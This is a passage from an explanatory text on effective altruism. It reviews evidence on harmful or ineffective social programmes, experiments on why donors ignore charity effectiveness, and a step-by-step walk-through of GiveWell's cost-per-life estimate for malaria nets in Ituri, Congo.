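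Politicians and broadcasters took little notice. In 2003, a year after the first edition of the review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to send pupils at risk of crime on prison tours. In 2011 the television channel A&E launched *Beyond Scared Straight*, which ran until 2015. In response to the launch, two Justice Department officials wrote in a newspaper that such programmes were ineffective and possibly harmful. The 2013 update of the review noted that the programmes were still in use. It did not recommend them, and said that any agency allowing them should evaluate them rigorously. Agencies have little reason to do so, because a visit costs almost nothing and most people find it easy to believe that fear deters.

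Organisations can respond differently when their funders want to know the results. Aizenman (2019) reported for American public radio on Evidence Action, a charity whose programme had made GiveWell's recommended list in 2017. In 2018 the charity asked GiveWell not to consider the programme, because it had not worked as hoped. Catherine Hollander of GiveWell said that this "makes us trust them more". Admitting the failure improved Evidence Action's reputation because the people whose opinion it cared about were looking at results.

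### Why grateful participants mislead

A television audience sees a tough boy in tears, promising to change, but not a similar boy who stayed at home that day, whom nobody thinks of interviewing. Similarly, the Cambridge-Somerville counsellors knew the boys they had helped but had no reason to meet the boys a coin toss had left out of the programme.

Gratitude on the scale McCord found is compatible with harm. If her figures are taken at face value, 58 of every 100 treated men had none of the bad outcomes she counted. Of the other 42, about 32 would have had one anyway, so the programme harmed about ten men on net. None of the ten could tell from his own life that he was not one of the 32. Most of the 100 could remember a kind adult who took them on trips, and could sincerely believe that they owed him a great deal. A survey of the men's opinions would also miss those who had died young.

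The men's testimony still has value. They knew best what the counselling had been like, and some of them counted it among the best things in their lives. McCord's outcomes leave out a happier childhood, which is worth something even if it prevents no crimes. But a man who says he would otherwise have gone to prison is guessing, and what happened to the untreated boy he was matched with is better evidence.

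Demand for a programme doesn't prove that it works either. Father Gregory Boyle, who runs a well-known Los Angeles centre for former gang members, told Freakonomics Radio that no gang member would come if the place didn't help. It may well help, but the boys who liked their counsellors in 1940 also kept coming to a programme that did harm.

McCord's son, Sayre-McCord, recalls in Doing Good Better's *How?*, a podcast episode from the Centre for Effective Altruism, that some people who had spent their careers on such programmes took her findings as an attack on the value of their work. Self-image may explain some of that reaction, but their main reply, that methods had improved since the 1930s, was reasonable. McCord answered that they might be right but had no credible evidence, only short-term reports from participants. Sayre-McCord was a volunteer mentor at the time. He decided that he could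 no longer justify it and withdrew, telling the boy that he was too busy. He admits that this could itself have done harm. One study of a 1940s programme was also weak evidence about his own effect on that boy.

### How often social programmes work

These two cases are not typical, though a writer who wants to show that good intentions backfire will naturally pick them. In 2014 Brandon Welsh, who now directs the Cambridge-Somerville study, and Michael Rocque examined 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention covering nearly 600 tests, and found harmful effects in roughly 4 per cent of them. The true rate may be lower, since by the usual statistical standard about one in forty programmes with no effect will look harmful by chance. But small trials with short follow-ups will miss some real harm.

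Doing little or no good is much more common than doing harm. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, counted 90 educational programmes that the US Department of Education's research institute had tested in randomised trials. Eleven had clearly positive effects, and the other 79 had weak or no effects. Someone had thought these programmes promising enough to pay for a trial, so untested ones are unlikely to do better on average.

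Psychotherapy and counselling in general have a better record. Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, combined nearly 400 controlled evaluations and found that the typical client ended up better off than 75 per cent of untreated people. Their paper, published a year before McCord's, rules out the conclusion that counselling is generally harmful.

The warning about unmeasured good deeds therefore rests less on harmful programmes than on the many that achieve very little while everyone involved feels that they are helping. Harmful and ineffective programmes are also hard to tell apart. The Cambridge-Somerville programme appeared to have made no difference after its first two follow-ups, and its harm was found only because McCord traced the men when they were in their forties.

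## What donors do when shown the evidence

Donors rarely see findings like McCord's about the charities they support. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combined small loans with business lessons for poor women abroad, had encouraging findings from a randomised trial in Peru. Women with access to its programme made 16 per cent more profit than women without it, and 27 per cent more in bad months. The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood helped the charity test how its donors would respond to this evidence. If people give mainly for the rewards of giving, good evidence should have little effect on many of them.

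### Two versions of a letter

Karlan and Wood (2014), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, analysed 34,673 letters that the charity posted to 21,643 past donors in June 2007 and October 2008. Each letter's version was chosen at random. The main 2007 versions began with Sebastiana, a widow in the high Andes who had borne nine children and recently received a loan of $64. The ordinary version ended with her dream of "a little land to farm" and her young son running up to hug her. The research version replaced this ending with a paragraph on studies in Peru that had used "rigorous scientific methodologies" and found rising profits. The 2008 letters featured Rita, who had five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees. Their research version gave the 16 and 27 per cent figures and explained that medical researchers use the same kind of trial. About half of these copies also named Yale as the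 researchers' university.

Karlan and Wood discarded another round, from March 2008, after finding that donors had been assigned letters by the date of their last gift rather than at random.

On average, the research made no detectable difference. About 17 per cent of donors gave within five months, and the research version changed that share by less than 0.05 percentage points. The margin of error was about 1.2 points, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

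Karlan and Wood suspected that this average hid two kinds of donor. In their model, a donor chooses the gift that makes this sum as large as possible:

*U = c + β·A(γg) + (1 − β)·e·W(g)*

*U* is the donor's satisfaction, *g* is the gift, and *c* is what the donor has left to spend on other things. *A* is the satisfaction from doing good, which depends on *γg*, the size of the gift multiplied by the good the donor believes each dollar does. *W* is warm glow, which depends on the size of the gift and not on what it achieves. The donor's emotional connection to the charity, *e*, makes the warm glow stronger or weaker. (In Bénabou and Tirole's formula above, *e* stood for effectiveness, which is *γ* here.) *β* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much altruism matters to this donor compared with warm glow. Both *A* and *W* rise as the gift grows, but by less and less.

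Good evidence raises *γ*. It may also lower *e*, because a paragraph about methodology replaces a boy hugging his mother. Earlier laboratory work gave some reason to expect a fall in *e*. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave less to feed a malnourished child when they also read statistics about famine in Africa. A donor with *β* = 0 gives only for warm glow, so evidence will never lead them to give more, and they will give less, or nothing, if *e* falls.

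The prediction is less obvious for a pure altruist, with *β* = 1. A more effective charity does more good per dollar, which is a reason to give more, but it also lets him achieve as much as before with a smaller gift. If *A* is a logarithm, these two effects cancel and his gift stays the same however effective the charity is. If *A* is a square root, which levels off more slowly, doubling *γ* doubles his gift. So a donor who doesn't respond to evidence that a charity is more effective than he thought may still care only about results.

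Nobody can observe *β*, so Karlan and Wood used the size of a donor's last gift before the letter as a rough substitute. They reasoned that, at a given income, people who care about results give larger sums to fewer charities, while people who want warm glow spread small gifts around. Their main estimate of how the research version changed a donor's chance of giving, with education and income at their averages, works out at:

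*change = −0.056 + 0.021 × ln(last gift) − 0.009*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and the last term combines the effects of education and income. The chance of giving fell by about 1.7 percentage points for a donor whose last gift was $10 (*ln* = 2.3) and rose by about 3 points for one whose last gift was $90 (*ln* = 4.5). The change is zero for a last gift of about $22, which is close to the typical past gift, so the average change was near zero.

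The trend is statistically significant across the whole range of donors, but when Karlan and Wood divided them into quarters by the size of the last gift, no quarter showed a significant effect alone. The pattern was much stronger among people who had given in the past year, who were probably more likely to open the envelope. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, splits the donors at $100. Past donors of larger sums who got the research version gave $12.98 more on average, on top of a usual $92.17. Past donors of smaller sums who got it were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, against a usual rate of 27.5 per cent.

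Karlan and Wood read this as evidence that large donors care about impact and small donors want the warm glow of giving. That may be right, but large donors may just be richer or better educated, so the size of a past gift is a poor guide to motive. Karlan and Wood checked for this only with census data on the places where donors lived, which is weak evidence about any individual donor.

The research version of the 2007 letter left out the original ending, so small donors may have given less because part of the story was missing, not because they objected to the evidence. That ending also thanked "caring people like you" for making Sebastiana's loan possible, so only the original version told readers they were caring. The fall in giving among small donors could therefore reflect warm glow, self-image or a liking for stories. Social image is less likely, because nobody else saw the gifts.

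Donors sometimes respond to ratings. Karlan and Wood cite Baris Yoruk's finding that an extra star from Charity Navigator, an American rating website, raised donations to little-known charities by 19.5 per cent but had no effect on donations to famous ones. However, the stars then reflected mostly finances and governance, so a donor could follow them without learning anything about a charity's impact.

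### Gifts that change nothing

Andreoni developed the theory of warm glow because pure altruism implies something that rarely happens. Suppose a man gives $100 a year to a hospital and cares only about how much money the hospital has in total. If the government taxes him an extra $10 and gives it to the hospital, he should cut his own gift to $90, because that leaves both him and the hospital where they were. Economists call this complete crowding out, and most estimates find that real crowding out falls well short of it. Andreoni's explanation is that the man values both the hospital's total funds and his own part in providing them. A tax payment adds to the total without giving him the satisfaction of a gift, so he doesn't treat the tax as equivalent to giving.

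In an experiment published in 2008, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman reduced their own donation to a charity by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave to it. If they had set aside $10 and the participant gave $4, they would add only $6, and the charity would still get $10. Most participants gave anyway, even though their gifts made no difference to the charity. A wish to help the charity doesn't easily explain this, though some participants may have misunderstood the rule or felt that the experimenters wanted to see generosity.

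In an experiment by Clair Null, published in 2011, members of service clubs divided $100 among three charities. Someone who wants to do the most good, and doesn't mind risk, should give the full $100 to whichever charity they expect to achieve most. Most members split the money. Null took this as a sign of warm glow, the pleasure of giving, which a person can feel three times by making three gifts.

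Splitting a donation can also be an honest mistake. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) asked people to choose between dividing a donation and giving all of it to the more effective of two charities. On a scale from 1 (dividing it certainly does more good) to 7 (concentrating it certainly does more good), the average answer was 4.23, close to the midpoint. People mostly did not know which did more good, and some of Null's club members may have thought they were being prudent.

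Some giving seems to bring the donor little reward. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door, warning some households the day before and giving others a box to tick if they wanted no visit. When people could avoid the fundraiser, fewer answered the door and small gifts declined, but large ones did not. Someone who hides from a fundraiser but gives when caught is trying to escape an awkward moment rather than seeking a warm glow, and the charity's results matter as little to him as to someone who gives for pleasure.

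### Like choosing a restaurant

People may also ignore effectiveness because they see giving as partly a matter of personal taste. *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that asked 126 people how far six kinds of choice should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures, with 7 as the most personal. Choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). Choosing a work of art scored higher (5.68), while mobile phones (3.88), investments (3.74) and medical treatments (3.42) scored lower.

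Berman and colleagues then asked 404 people about a woman called Mary, who was deciding between two charities. For $100, Hunger Care in Africa could feed five children for a month, and Jump Start Your Community could give one homeless person two hours of job training. Some participants read that Mary felt connected to people in poor countries, and others that she felt connected to her local community. The researchers asked some of them where she should give, and others where she should give to do the greatest good for the greatest number. Participants answered on a scale with the African charity at 7. When Mary felt connected to her local community, the answers averaged 3.00 for where she should give and 4.55 for where she would do the most good. When she felt connected to people in poor countries, the two averages were closer, at 5.26 and 5.59.

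The gap between 3.00 and 4.55 supports the most common reading of this result, that people want Mary to follow her heart at the expense of doing good. But 4.55 is only a little above the midpoint, so many participants were not convinced that feeding five children did more good than two hours of training. Their rating of which did more good was also higher, at 5.59, when Mary cared about distant people, although each charity achieved the same in both stories. Some participants seem to have judged effectiveness partly by what she liked.

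In another experiment, 401 people imagined using a trusted website to put $250 into either a charity or a share. They chose from 18 options that the website had rated for effectiveness or for financial return. Of those choosing a share, 50 per cent picked the top-rated one, compared with 32 per cent of those choosing a charity. Donors therefore cared less about ratings than investors did, but they still picked the top charity more often than the 6 per cent or so expected by chance. On average, donors picked an option ranked about fourth and investors one ranked about third. Distrust of charity ratings doesn't explain the difference, because participants thought it slightly more possible to rate charities objectively than investments.

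The same people might take effectiveness more seriously in a role other than donor. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in Britain to choose one department of a medical research centre to fund. Some imagined themselves as private donors and others as the centre's president. An independent firm had rated the departments out of 100 for benefit to patients, giving arthritis research 92, heart disease 86 and cancer 74. The role made no difference when participants did not see these ratings, but when they did, the odds of choosing a higher-rated department were 2.2 times as high for presidents as for donors. Schubert and Caviola describe the result as a reversal, with most donors favouring cancer and most presidents arthritis.

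Vanity alone doesn't easily explain this. A president who funds arthritis research has as much chance to feel generous as a donor does, but other people hold only the president responsible for the outcome. Berman and colleagues tested this by asking 227 people to judge a Mr Peterson, who had funded either the best or the worst of three departments. When he was the president, choosing the worst lowered the average rating of his decision from 5.65 to 3.89 out of 7. When he was a donor, it fell only from 5.56 to 4.83. Participants also rated the donor 0.59 of a point less altruistic for choosing the worst department.

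When onlookers know what a donation achieved, they take some account of it, so a donor's social image can depend a little on impact. But onlookers rarely know this outside an experiment.

Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical. Berman and colleagues suspect that real appeals, with their photographs and stories, lead people to rely even more on their feelings. That is plausible, but people may also take more care when the money is real.

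### Three explanations of ineffective giving

The evidence so far leaves three possible explanations. Donors may be seeking a personal reward that does not depend on results, as effective altruists tend to suspect. They may want results but not know how to get them. Or they may be following a social norm that giving is a private matter and no one has to choose the best option. These explanations suggest different remedies. Information should help donors who don't know how to get results, but it should do little for those who want a warm glow and not much more for those who think they are entitled to choose whatever they like.

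Caviola and colleagues compared ignorance and preference as reasons for giving less effectively. They gave 404 Americans six choices between a more and a less effective way to donate. Half got an explanation of which option was more effective and why. Within each half, some said where they would give their own money and others said which option they thought was more effective. The table gives the average answers, with 7 meaning "definitely the more effective option" and 4 meaning "unsure".

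| Less effective option / more effective option | Would give, uninformed | Would give, informed | Thinks more effective, uninformed | Thinks more effective, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overheads / more good per dollar | 2.03 | 4.80 | 2.31 | 5.65 |
| Local health charity / foreign health charity | 2.33 | 3.88 | 4.33 | 5.66 |
| Disaster relief / recurring illness | 2.75 | 5.38 | 3.90 | 5.81 |
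| Certain result / larger expected result | 2.23 | 4.07 | 2.84 | 5.12 |
| Splitting the gift / giving all to the better charity | 3.22 | 4.83 | 4.23 | 5.75 |
| One identified victim / several unnamed victims | 3.91 | 5.17 | 5.97 | 6.07 |

Ignorance explains much of the result in the overheads row. Uninformed people thought that the charity with low overheads was the better one, and when they learned otherwise their choices moved by almost three points. Ignorance explains little of the result in the last row, because people already knew that helping several victims was more effective than helping one (5.97) but were still unsure which they would do (3.91). It explains only part of the preference for local charity. Uninformed people had no clear view about which charity did more good. Informed people mostly accepted that the foreign one did, but on average they still leaned slightly towards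 the local one.

Caviola and colleagues also asked participants how much they wanted their donations to do the greatest good for the greatest number. The average answer was 6.06 out of 7, though a high rating could be a flattering thing to say about oneself. Among informed participants, those who said they cared more about doing the most good chose markedly better charities (a correlation of 0.52). Among uninformed participants, they chose slightly worse ones, if anything (−0.19), and a follow-up study found no relation.

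In the follow-up to another experiment, 297 people imagined having $1,000 to give to any charity in the world. Of the 141 who received no guidance, none chose a charity that a panel of five experts considered highly effective. The other 156 read that a few charities do far more good than most, and got a link to GiveWell's recommendations. Of these, 63 (40 per cent) chose a highly effective charity. The experts were researchers involved in effective altruism, so their ratings reflect the movement's own judgement.

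Of the other 93 informed people, only 12 named a highly effective charity as the world's best and then gave their imaginary $1,000 to a different one. The remaining 81 said the world's best charity was one that the experts did not rate highly. Very few people, then, knowingly gave up effectiveness for something they preferred. This does not show that the rest were simply ignorant, because they had the answer one click away. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people tend to reject information which implies that their favourite charity isn't among the best, which would mean that their apparent ignorance is partly preference.

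People also underestimate how much the choice of charity matters. Caviola, Schubert and others reported in a separate 2020 paper that lay people thought the best charities for the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts put the figure at 100 times. Someone who believes the lower figure and gives to an average charity thinks she is giving up only a third of the good she could do. Telling people the higher figure led them to give more to the best charity, but Schubert and Caviola report that the effect was smaller than one might expect.

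In their book, Schubert and Caviola give most weight to the norm that donors need not choose the more effective charity. They asked people to imagine getting leaflets from two malaria charities, one of which could save ten times as many children with the same money. Most participants saw nothing wrong with giving to neither, or with giving to the less effective one. Participants in another group, who imagined having time to save either ten children or one from drowning in a pond, were more likely to say that one must save the ten. Schubert and Caviola attribute the contrast to felt responsibility, which fell in their experiments when other people could also have helped. A passer-by at a pond may be the only person who can save the children, whereas a donor knows that there are millions of other donors and may also assume that using the money effectively is the charity's job.

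In a 2015 American survey, 38 per cent of donors did some research before giving, and 9 per cent compared several charities. In a 2010 survey from the same series, 90 per cent said effectiveness was one of their key criteria, and 72 per cent thought the charities they gave to were effective.

The norm also affects donors' reputations. People judge a donor's character more by the size of a gift than by its results, and calculation can even count against a donor. Schubert and Caviola cite a study in which people saw donors who gave from empathy as warmer and more trustworthy than donors who relied on cost-effectiveness estimates. Schubert and Caviola think people do little to encourage effective giving, but not that people generally disapprove of it.

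A norm of effective giving conflicts with self-regard less than it appears to, because what people are proud of depends on what those around them admire. Where people praise donors for the size and warmth of their gifts, donors will take pride in size and warmth. A research-centre president with the same vanity would look for the best rating. Effective altruists therefore have good reason to care which norm prevails, and their movement is partly an attempt to create a community in which careless giving is embarrassing.

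### Choosing not to know

None of these experiments shows anyone protecting a flattering view of themselves. The best evidence for that comes from games in which people can decide whether to learn how their choices affect somebody else, such as the one by Dana and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole discuss.

In a typical game, a player chooses between $6 and $5 for himself. In the version with full information, he knows that taking $6 leaves an anonymous partner with $1, while taking $5 gives the partner $5 as well. In the other version, there is an even chance that the partner's payments are swapped, so that taking $6 is best for both. The player can find out whether they are by clicking a button, for free.

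In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and four colleagues pooled the results of 22 research projects covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. With full information, 55 per cent chose the generous option. When people could avoid the information, 40 per cent did so, and the share of generous choices dropped to 39 per cent. About one person in six would therefore make a sacrifice if told it was needed, but not if they had to ask.

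Self-image offers one explanation. Someone who takes $6 knowing that it costs his partner $4 has learned something unpleasant about himself. Someone who takes it without looking can tell himself that it probably did no harm, or even helped. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), by Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele, models this formally. Much as in Bénabou and Tirole's formula, a person judges his own character by his actions. A selfish act is weaker evidence of bad character when he doesn't know its consequences, so it does less damage to his self-respect.

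Laziness could produce the same pattern, so Vu and her colleagues looked for a sign that the ignorance was deliberate. People who clicked the button to see the information were about seven percentage points more likely to choose generously than people who had it from the start. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Margarita Leib argue that this could not happen if people skipped the button only out of confusion, laziness or indifference. They argue that people ignore the information at least partly to avoid judging themselves.

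People who click to see how their choice affects their partner are more generous than average. This counts against confusion as the reason others don't click, but not against indifference. People who don't care about their partners have no reason to click, while those who do care will click and then choose generously, so the clickers would be more generous even if no one were protecting their self-image. The fall in generous choices from 55 to 39 per cent is better evidence of self-image protection, because it means that some people who would have been generous were not. Even so, a mildly kind person in a hurry might skip the button without looking for an excuse.

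Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much of the avoidance comes from concern for image. They ran the usual game alongside a version in which the player's own payment went to another stranger. Players could still click to see the information and still decided two people's earnings, but they had nothing to gain, so they could not be avoiding the information in order to be selfish with a clear conscience. Anyone who wanted to appear fair, to himself or to others, could click and then choose the fair option without losing money. Any extra avoidance in the usual game must therefore come from concern for image.

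Across six studies with 6,421 participants, concern for self-image led to some extra avoidance of information, but less than half as much as the usual method of estimating it suggests. That method counts unselfish people who fail to click for the information as protecting their image, when many are inattentive, confused or reluctant to weigh one stranger's interests against another's. The result held for both online workers and American students in a laboratory, and for payments ten times as large.

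It is uncertain how far this applies to charity. In the game, a player can gain a dollar by staying ignorant. A donor gains no money by not checking on a charity, because she has already made the gift. But by checking she could lose the pleasure of the gift and her belief that it was a good one, and players in these games have nothing of that sort to lose. The donors who went on believing in their favourite charities after reading about GiveWell are a closer match, but Caviola and colleagues did not test whether these donors were protecting their self-image or trusted the charity more than they trusted GiveWell.

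People also avoid emotional appeals. Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Giving as a self-control problem*, let 1,400 people decide whether to watch a video before being asked for a donation. An emotional video raised giving, and people avoided it more often than an unemotional one. Some of them presumably knew it would make them give more. Households had similarly avoided DellaVigna's fundraisers. In both cases the information or appeal could cost people money, so it is hard to say whether they were protecting their self-image or their finances.

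### Performance figures as an excuse

Donors can use measurements of a charity's performance as an excuse to keep their money, even though effective altruists propose measurement as the cure for self-serving giving. Christine Exley showed this in *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give* (2020). One experiment used the share of animals that left three Californian shelters alive, which was 97, 82 and 66 per cent. Someone might reasonably value a donation to the last shelter less, so Exley tested whether people would value it even less when the alternative was keeping the money.

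She needed to compare payments to charity with payments to oneself, so she asked participants to choose repeatedly between a fixed sum for themselves and a donation of varying size, and noted where they switched. Someone who is indifferent between a dollar for a charity and 40 cents for himself should find the two equally attractive as alternatives to giving to a shelter. A shelter's weak record should therefore count against it equally whichever alternative is offered. But the record counted for more when participants stood to keep the money, which suggests that they were using it as an excuse not to give.

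Exley and Kessler (2017), in *The better is the enemy of the good*, found the same behaviour when participants already knew the information they were given. Nearly 1,600 people each made 48 choices between a fixed alternative and a bundle of small donations to state chapters of Make-A-Wish, such as 55 cents each to the chapters in Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Maine. In some choices, Exley and Kessler added a line to the bundle stating that another chapter, say Utah's, would get nothing. The line did not change the donations, and participants already knew that unlisted chapters got nothing.

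It still made people less likely to choose the bundle, and its effect was larger than that of a genuine extra donation that raised the total by a third. This was a harmless quirk of attention when the alternative was money for another part of Make-A-Wish, but the effect was 2.5 to 4 times as large when the alternative was money for the participant. People with a reason to turn the bundle down were much more sensitive to the fact that it could have been better.

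Exley and Kessler later argued in *Motivated Errors* (2024) that people make more mistakes of several kinds when the mistakes allow them to be selfish. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reran the original code on the original data for the Institute for Replication, which checks published research. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, they reported that they had reproduced every result exactly, though they criticised the code as poorly documented. Their check rules out calculation errors, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would behave the same way.

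The finding matters for effective altruism because the movement's message is largely that most donations could have done much more good. Someone who hears that the charity collecting at the door does a hundredth as much good as the best one may look up the best one and give to it. He may also give nothing and feel good about himself for being discerning. That outcome is worse than an ineffective gift, and it costs him less.

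Freedom from Hunger's letters suggest that good news about a charity gives donors little excuse to give less, since average giving did not fall. But the charity sent only evidence in its own favour and gave donors no better charity to compare it with. The strength of the excuse also depends on where the money would otherwise go. In Exley and Kessler's experiment, the excuse was strongest when participants could keep the money, and much weaker when it was going to charity in any case. People who pledge a tenth of their income, as members of Giving What We Can do, have already committed the money to charity for as long as they keep the pledge. If they learn that a charity performs badly, they can only use that as a reason to choose another.

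## Bed nets, deworming and how impact is measured

A donor who turns down the charity at her door to look for a better one will probably end up on GiveWell's website, which lists mosquito nets among its top recommendations. GiveWell estimates that nets save a life for a few thousand dollars. That is the best-known figure to come from effective altruism's effort to measure impact, and GiveWell publishes most of the numbers behind it, so readers can see how much rests on measurement and how much on judgement.

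### From a net to a protected child

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity with about 15 staff, buys insecticide-treated nets, which block mosquitoes and also kill or repel them. National malaria programmes and their partners give the nets away in mass campaigns, normally every three years. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for a campaign in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell (2026) published its estimate for Ituri in July, and it is the latest to set out every main step of the calculation.

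An earlier grant of about $10 million had bought 4.4 million nets for Ituri, and the new one pays to ship and distribute them. Together that comes to about $4.45 a net. Some families will not use their nets, and most of the people who sleep under one will be older than five, while malaria mainly kills younger children. GiveWell expects 62 per cent of the nets to be used. In its worked example for Uganda, in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), 1.8 people sleep under each net in use and 17 per cent of them are under five, so a net in use protects about 0.3 young children. Using the same ratio for Ituri gives GiveWell's published cost per child:

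$4.45 ÷ (0.62 × 0.3) ≈ $24 per child under five

The 62 per cent figure is partly a judgement. Outside modellers had told GiveWell that net use in Ituri was among the lowest in the country. GiveWell suspected that the survey behind this was done just before or during a campaign, when old nets were worn out, so it compromised by cutting its national figure by 15 per cent. People also tend to overstate their net use when an interviewer asks.

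A grant of $9.6 million reaches 400,000 young children at $24 each. GiveWell counts the full cost of buying and delivering the nets, even though this grant pays only for delivery. It estimates that 24 per cent of these children would have slept under a net anyway, such as one from a clinic, which leaves about 304,000 who gain protection. The evidence for this counterfactual estimate is thin. In 2023 GiveWell assumed that 5 to 10 per cent would have had nets, as in the comparison groups of trials from the 1980s and 1990s, but it already suspected that the true figure was closer to 20 per cent.

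Nets wear out quickly in Congo. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell cites a national survey in which more than 80 per cent of babies under one slept under a net just after a campaign. About half did after two years, and about a fifth after three. For Ituri, GiveWell estimates that each net provides the equivalent of 1.5 years of protection at the strength seen in the trials, so the 304,000 children get about 456,000 years of protection in total.

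### Deaths with and without nets

The next step is to estimate how many of these children would have died of malaria without a net. Records of causes of death in Congo are unreliable, so researchers have to model the causes. For the country as a whole, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) averages three estimates of the share of children who die before the age of five (6.8, 9.0 and 9.3 per cent). It attributes 35.5 per cent of those deaths directly to malaria. For every 100 of these malaria deaths, it adds 57 from other illnesses that malaria made worse, which brings malaria's share to 56 per cent. Researchers who examined tissue from dead children in Sierra Leone, where malaria is similarly common, found malaria among the causes in 43 per cent of cases.

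GiveWell puts the risk in Ituri at 1.1 per cent a year, but it has little confidence in such figures. In an account of grants it made in December 2024, also titled *Against Malaria Foundation*, it says its sources sometimes differ by more than 100 per cent, for reasons it does not understand. It gave a 50 per cent chance that its own estimates of malaria deaths in the countries concerned would change by more than a quarter by December 2026.

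The effect of nets is the best-measured part of the estimate. A 2018 review by Joseph Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, covered 23 randomised trials. In five trials that compared treated nets with no nets, treated nets reduced malaria cases by 45 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 52). In five trials, almost all different from the first five, they reduced child deaths from all causes by 17 per cent (11 to 23).

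GiveWell starts from the 45 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of the people offered nets in those trials used them, so it divides by 0.7 and gets a reduction of 64 per cent for someone who sleeps under a net. Mosquitoes have since become more resistant to the insecticide, so for Uganda it takes off 11 per cent. It then takes off 5 per cent in case the trials were flawed and another 5 per cent in case they don't apply to today's campaigns:

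0.64 × 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

The figure for Ituri is 50 per cent. GiveWell also assumes that nets reduce malaria deaths by the same proportion as malaria cases, which the trials did not test directly. Only two trials counted severe cases, which fell by about as much as mild ones.

### The cost of averting a death

Putting the steps together gives the cost of averting the death of one child under five in Ituri:

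$24 ÷ (0.76 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5) ≈ $3,800

The 0.76 is the share of children who would not otherwise have had a net. The whole grant averts about 2,500 deaths of young children.

GiveWell then makes several adjustments and arrives at $3,700 per life saved, which is close to the unadjusted figure only because the adjustments nearly cancel out. Nets also save older children and adults, and counting them would lower the cost to about $2,700, if GiveWell weighs their lives here as it did in 2023. But GiveWell also reduces its estimate of the benefit by 25 per cent for problems with delivery and monitoring, which are likely in a province where insecurity limits inspection, and by small amounts for the effect on other funders. These reductions raise the cost to about $3,750, which matches the published figure allowing for rounding.

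The table shows the main inputs. The staff chose the ranges and think the true value is as likely to lie inside as outside.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | Mostly measured (prices, budgets, surveys of net use) |
| Would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | Judged from sparse surveys |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | Measured wear, judged comparison with the trials |
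| Yearly risk of death from malaria | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | Modelled from incomplete records |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | Measured in trials, then adjusted by judgement |
| Delivery and monitoring problems | −25% | −50% to 0% | Judged |
| Money other funders would have spent | −4% | −6% to −1% | Judged |

Most of the uncertainty is about the risk of death rather than the effect of the nets. The first calculation gives about $9,600 per death averted if the risk is 0.44 per cent and about $2,300 if it is 1.8 per cent. Another trial of nets would do little to narrow that range.

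Until 2025 GiveWell thought there was a 15 per cent chance that someone else would pay for the Ituri campaign. It lowered the chance to 5 per cent after the United States reduced foreign aid and the Global Fund, the biggest malaria funder, cut its grants. The expected loss of impact is less than 5 per cent, because a funder spared the cost would spend the money on something else useful. Lechterman had criticised GiveWell for knowing little about what governments would have done in its absence. GiveWell now estimates this numerically, after interviewing officials and studying past budgets.

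In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for AMF to supply 92 million nets across Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell counts only 46 million of these nets as additional. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and it is now expected to spend that sum on delivery alone. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death. It also warns that other funders may cut their commitments when one donor pays for about two thirds of a country's campaigns.

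GiveWell compares nets with programmes that do other kinds of good by converting every benefit into a common unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In 2023 it valued averting a young child's death at 116 units. It rates the Ituri campaign at 16 times its benchmark, which is its old estimate of the value of giving cash to poor families. In 2024 it concluded that cash does three to four times as much good as it had thought, but it kept the old benchmark so that it could go on comparing programmes. By its current estimate, nets in Ituri are therefore only four or five times as good as cash, which a donor who reads "16 times" could easily miss.

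### Testing the estimate

For years GiveWell paid more attention to predicting the effects of its grants than to checking them afterwards, and in 2023 it called this a weakness. For the Congo grant, it looked for evidence that past campaigns had worked. The campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before one.

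The blog post announcing the findings has the heading "Nets significantly reduce child deaths in DRC", but GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* is more cautious. Children born in the year after a campaign had 16 per cent lower mortality, with a confidence interval running from a large fall to a slight rise. The result was statistically significant when all the groups born after a campaign were combined. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14 per cent in the first year, so the survey is consistent with the model, but also with a much smaller effect. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and in August 2026 GiveWell was still reviewing the results. According to *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell also hired a Congolese firm to interview households, who confirmed the records of nets received.

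*A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025), the Happier Lives Institute's outside review of the same spreadsheets, proposes several changes to the net estimate that would together lower the effect by 29 per cent. For Ituri, that would reduce the estimate from 16 times the benchmark to about 11. Nets would still qualify, since GiveWell required at least 6 when it approved its 2026 grant.

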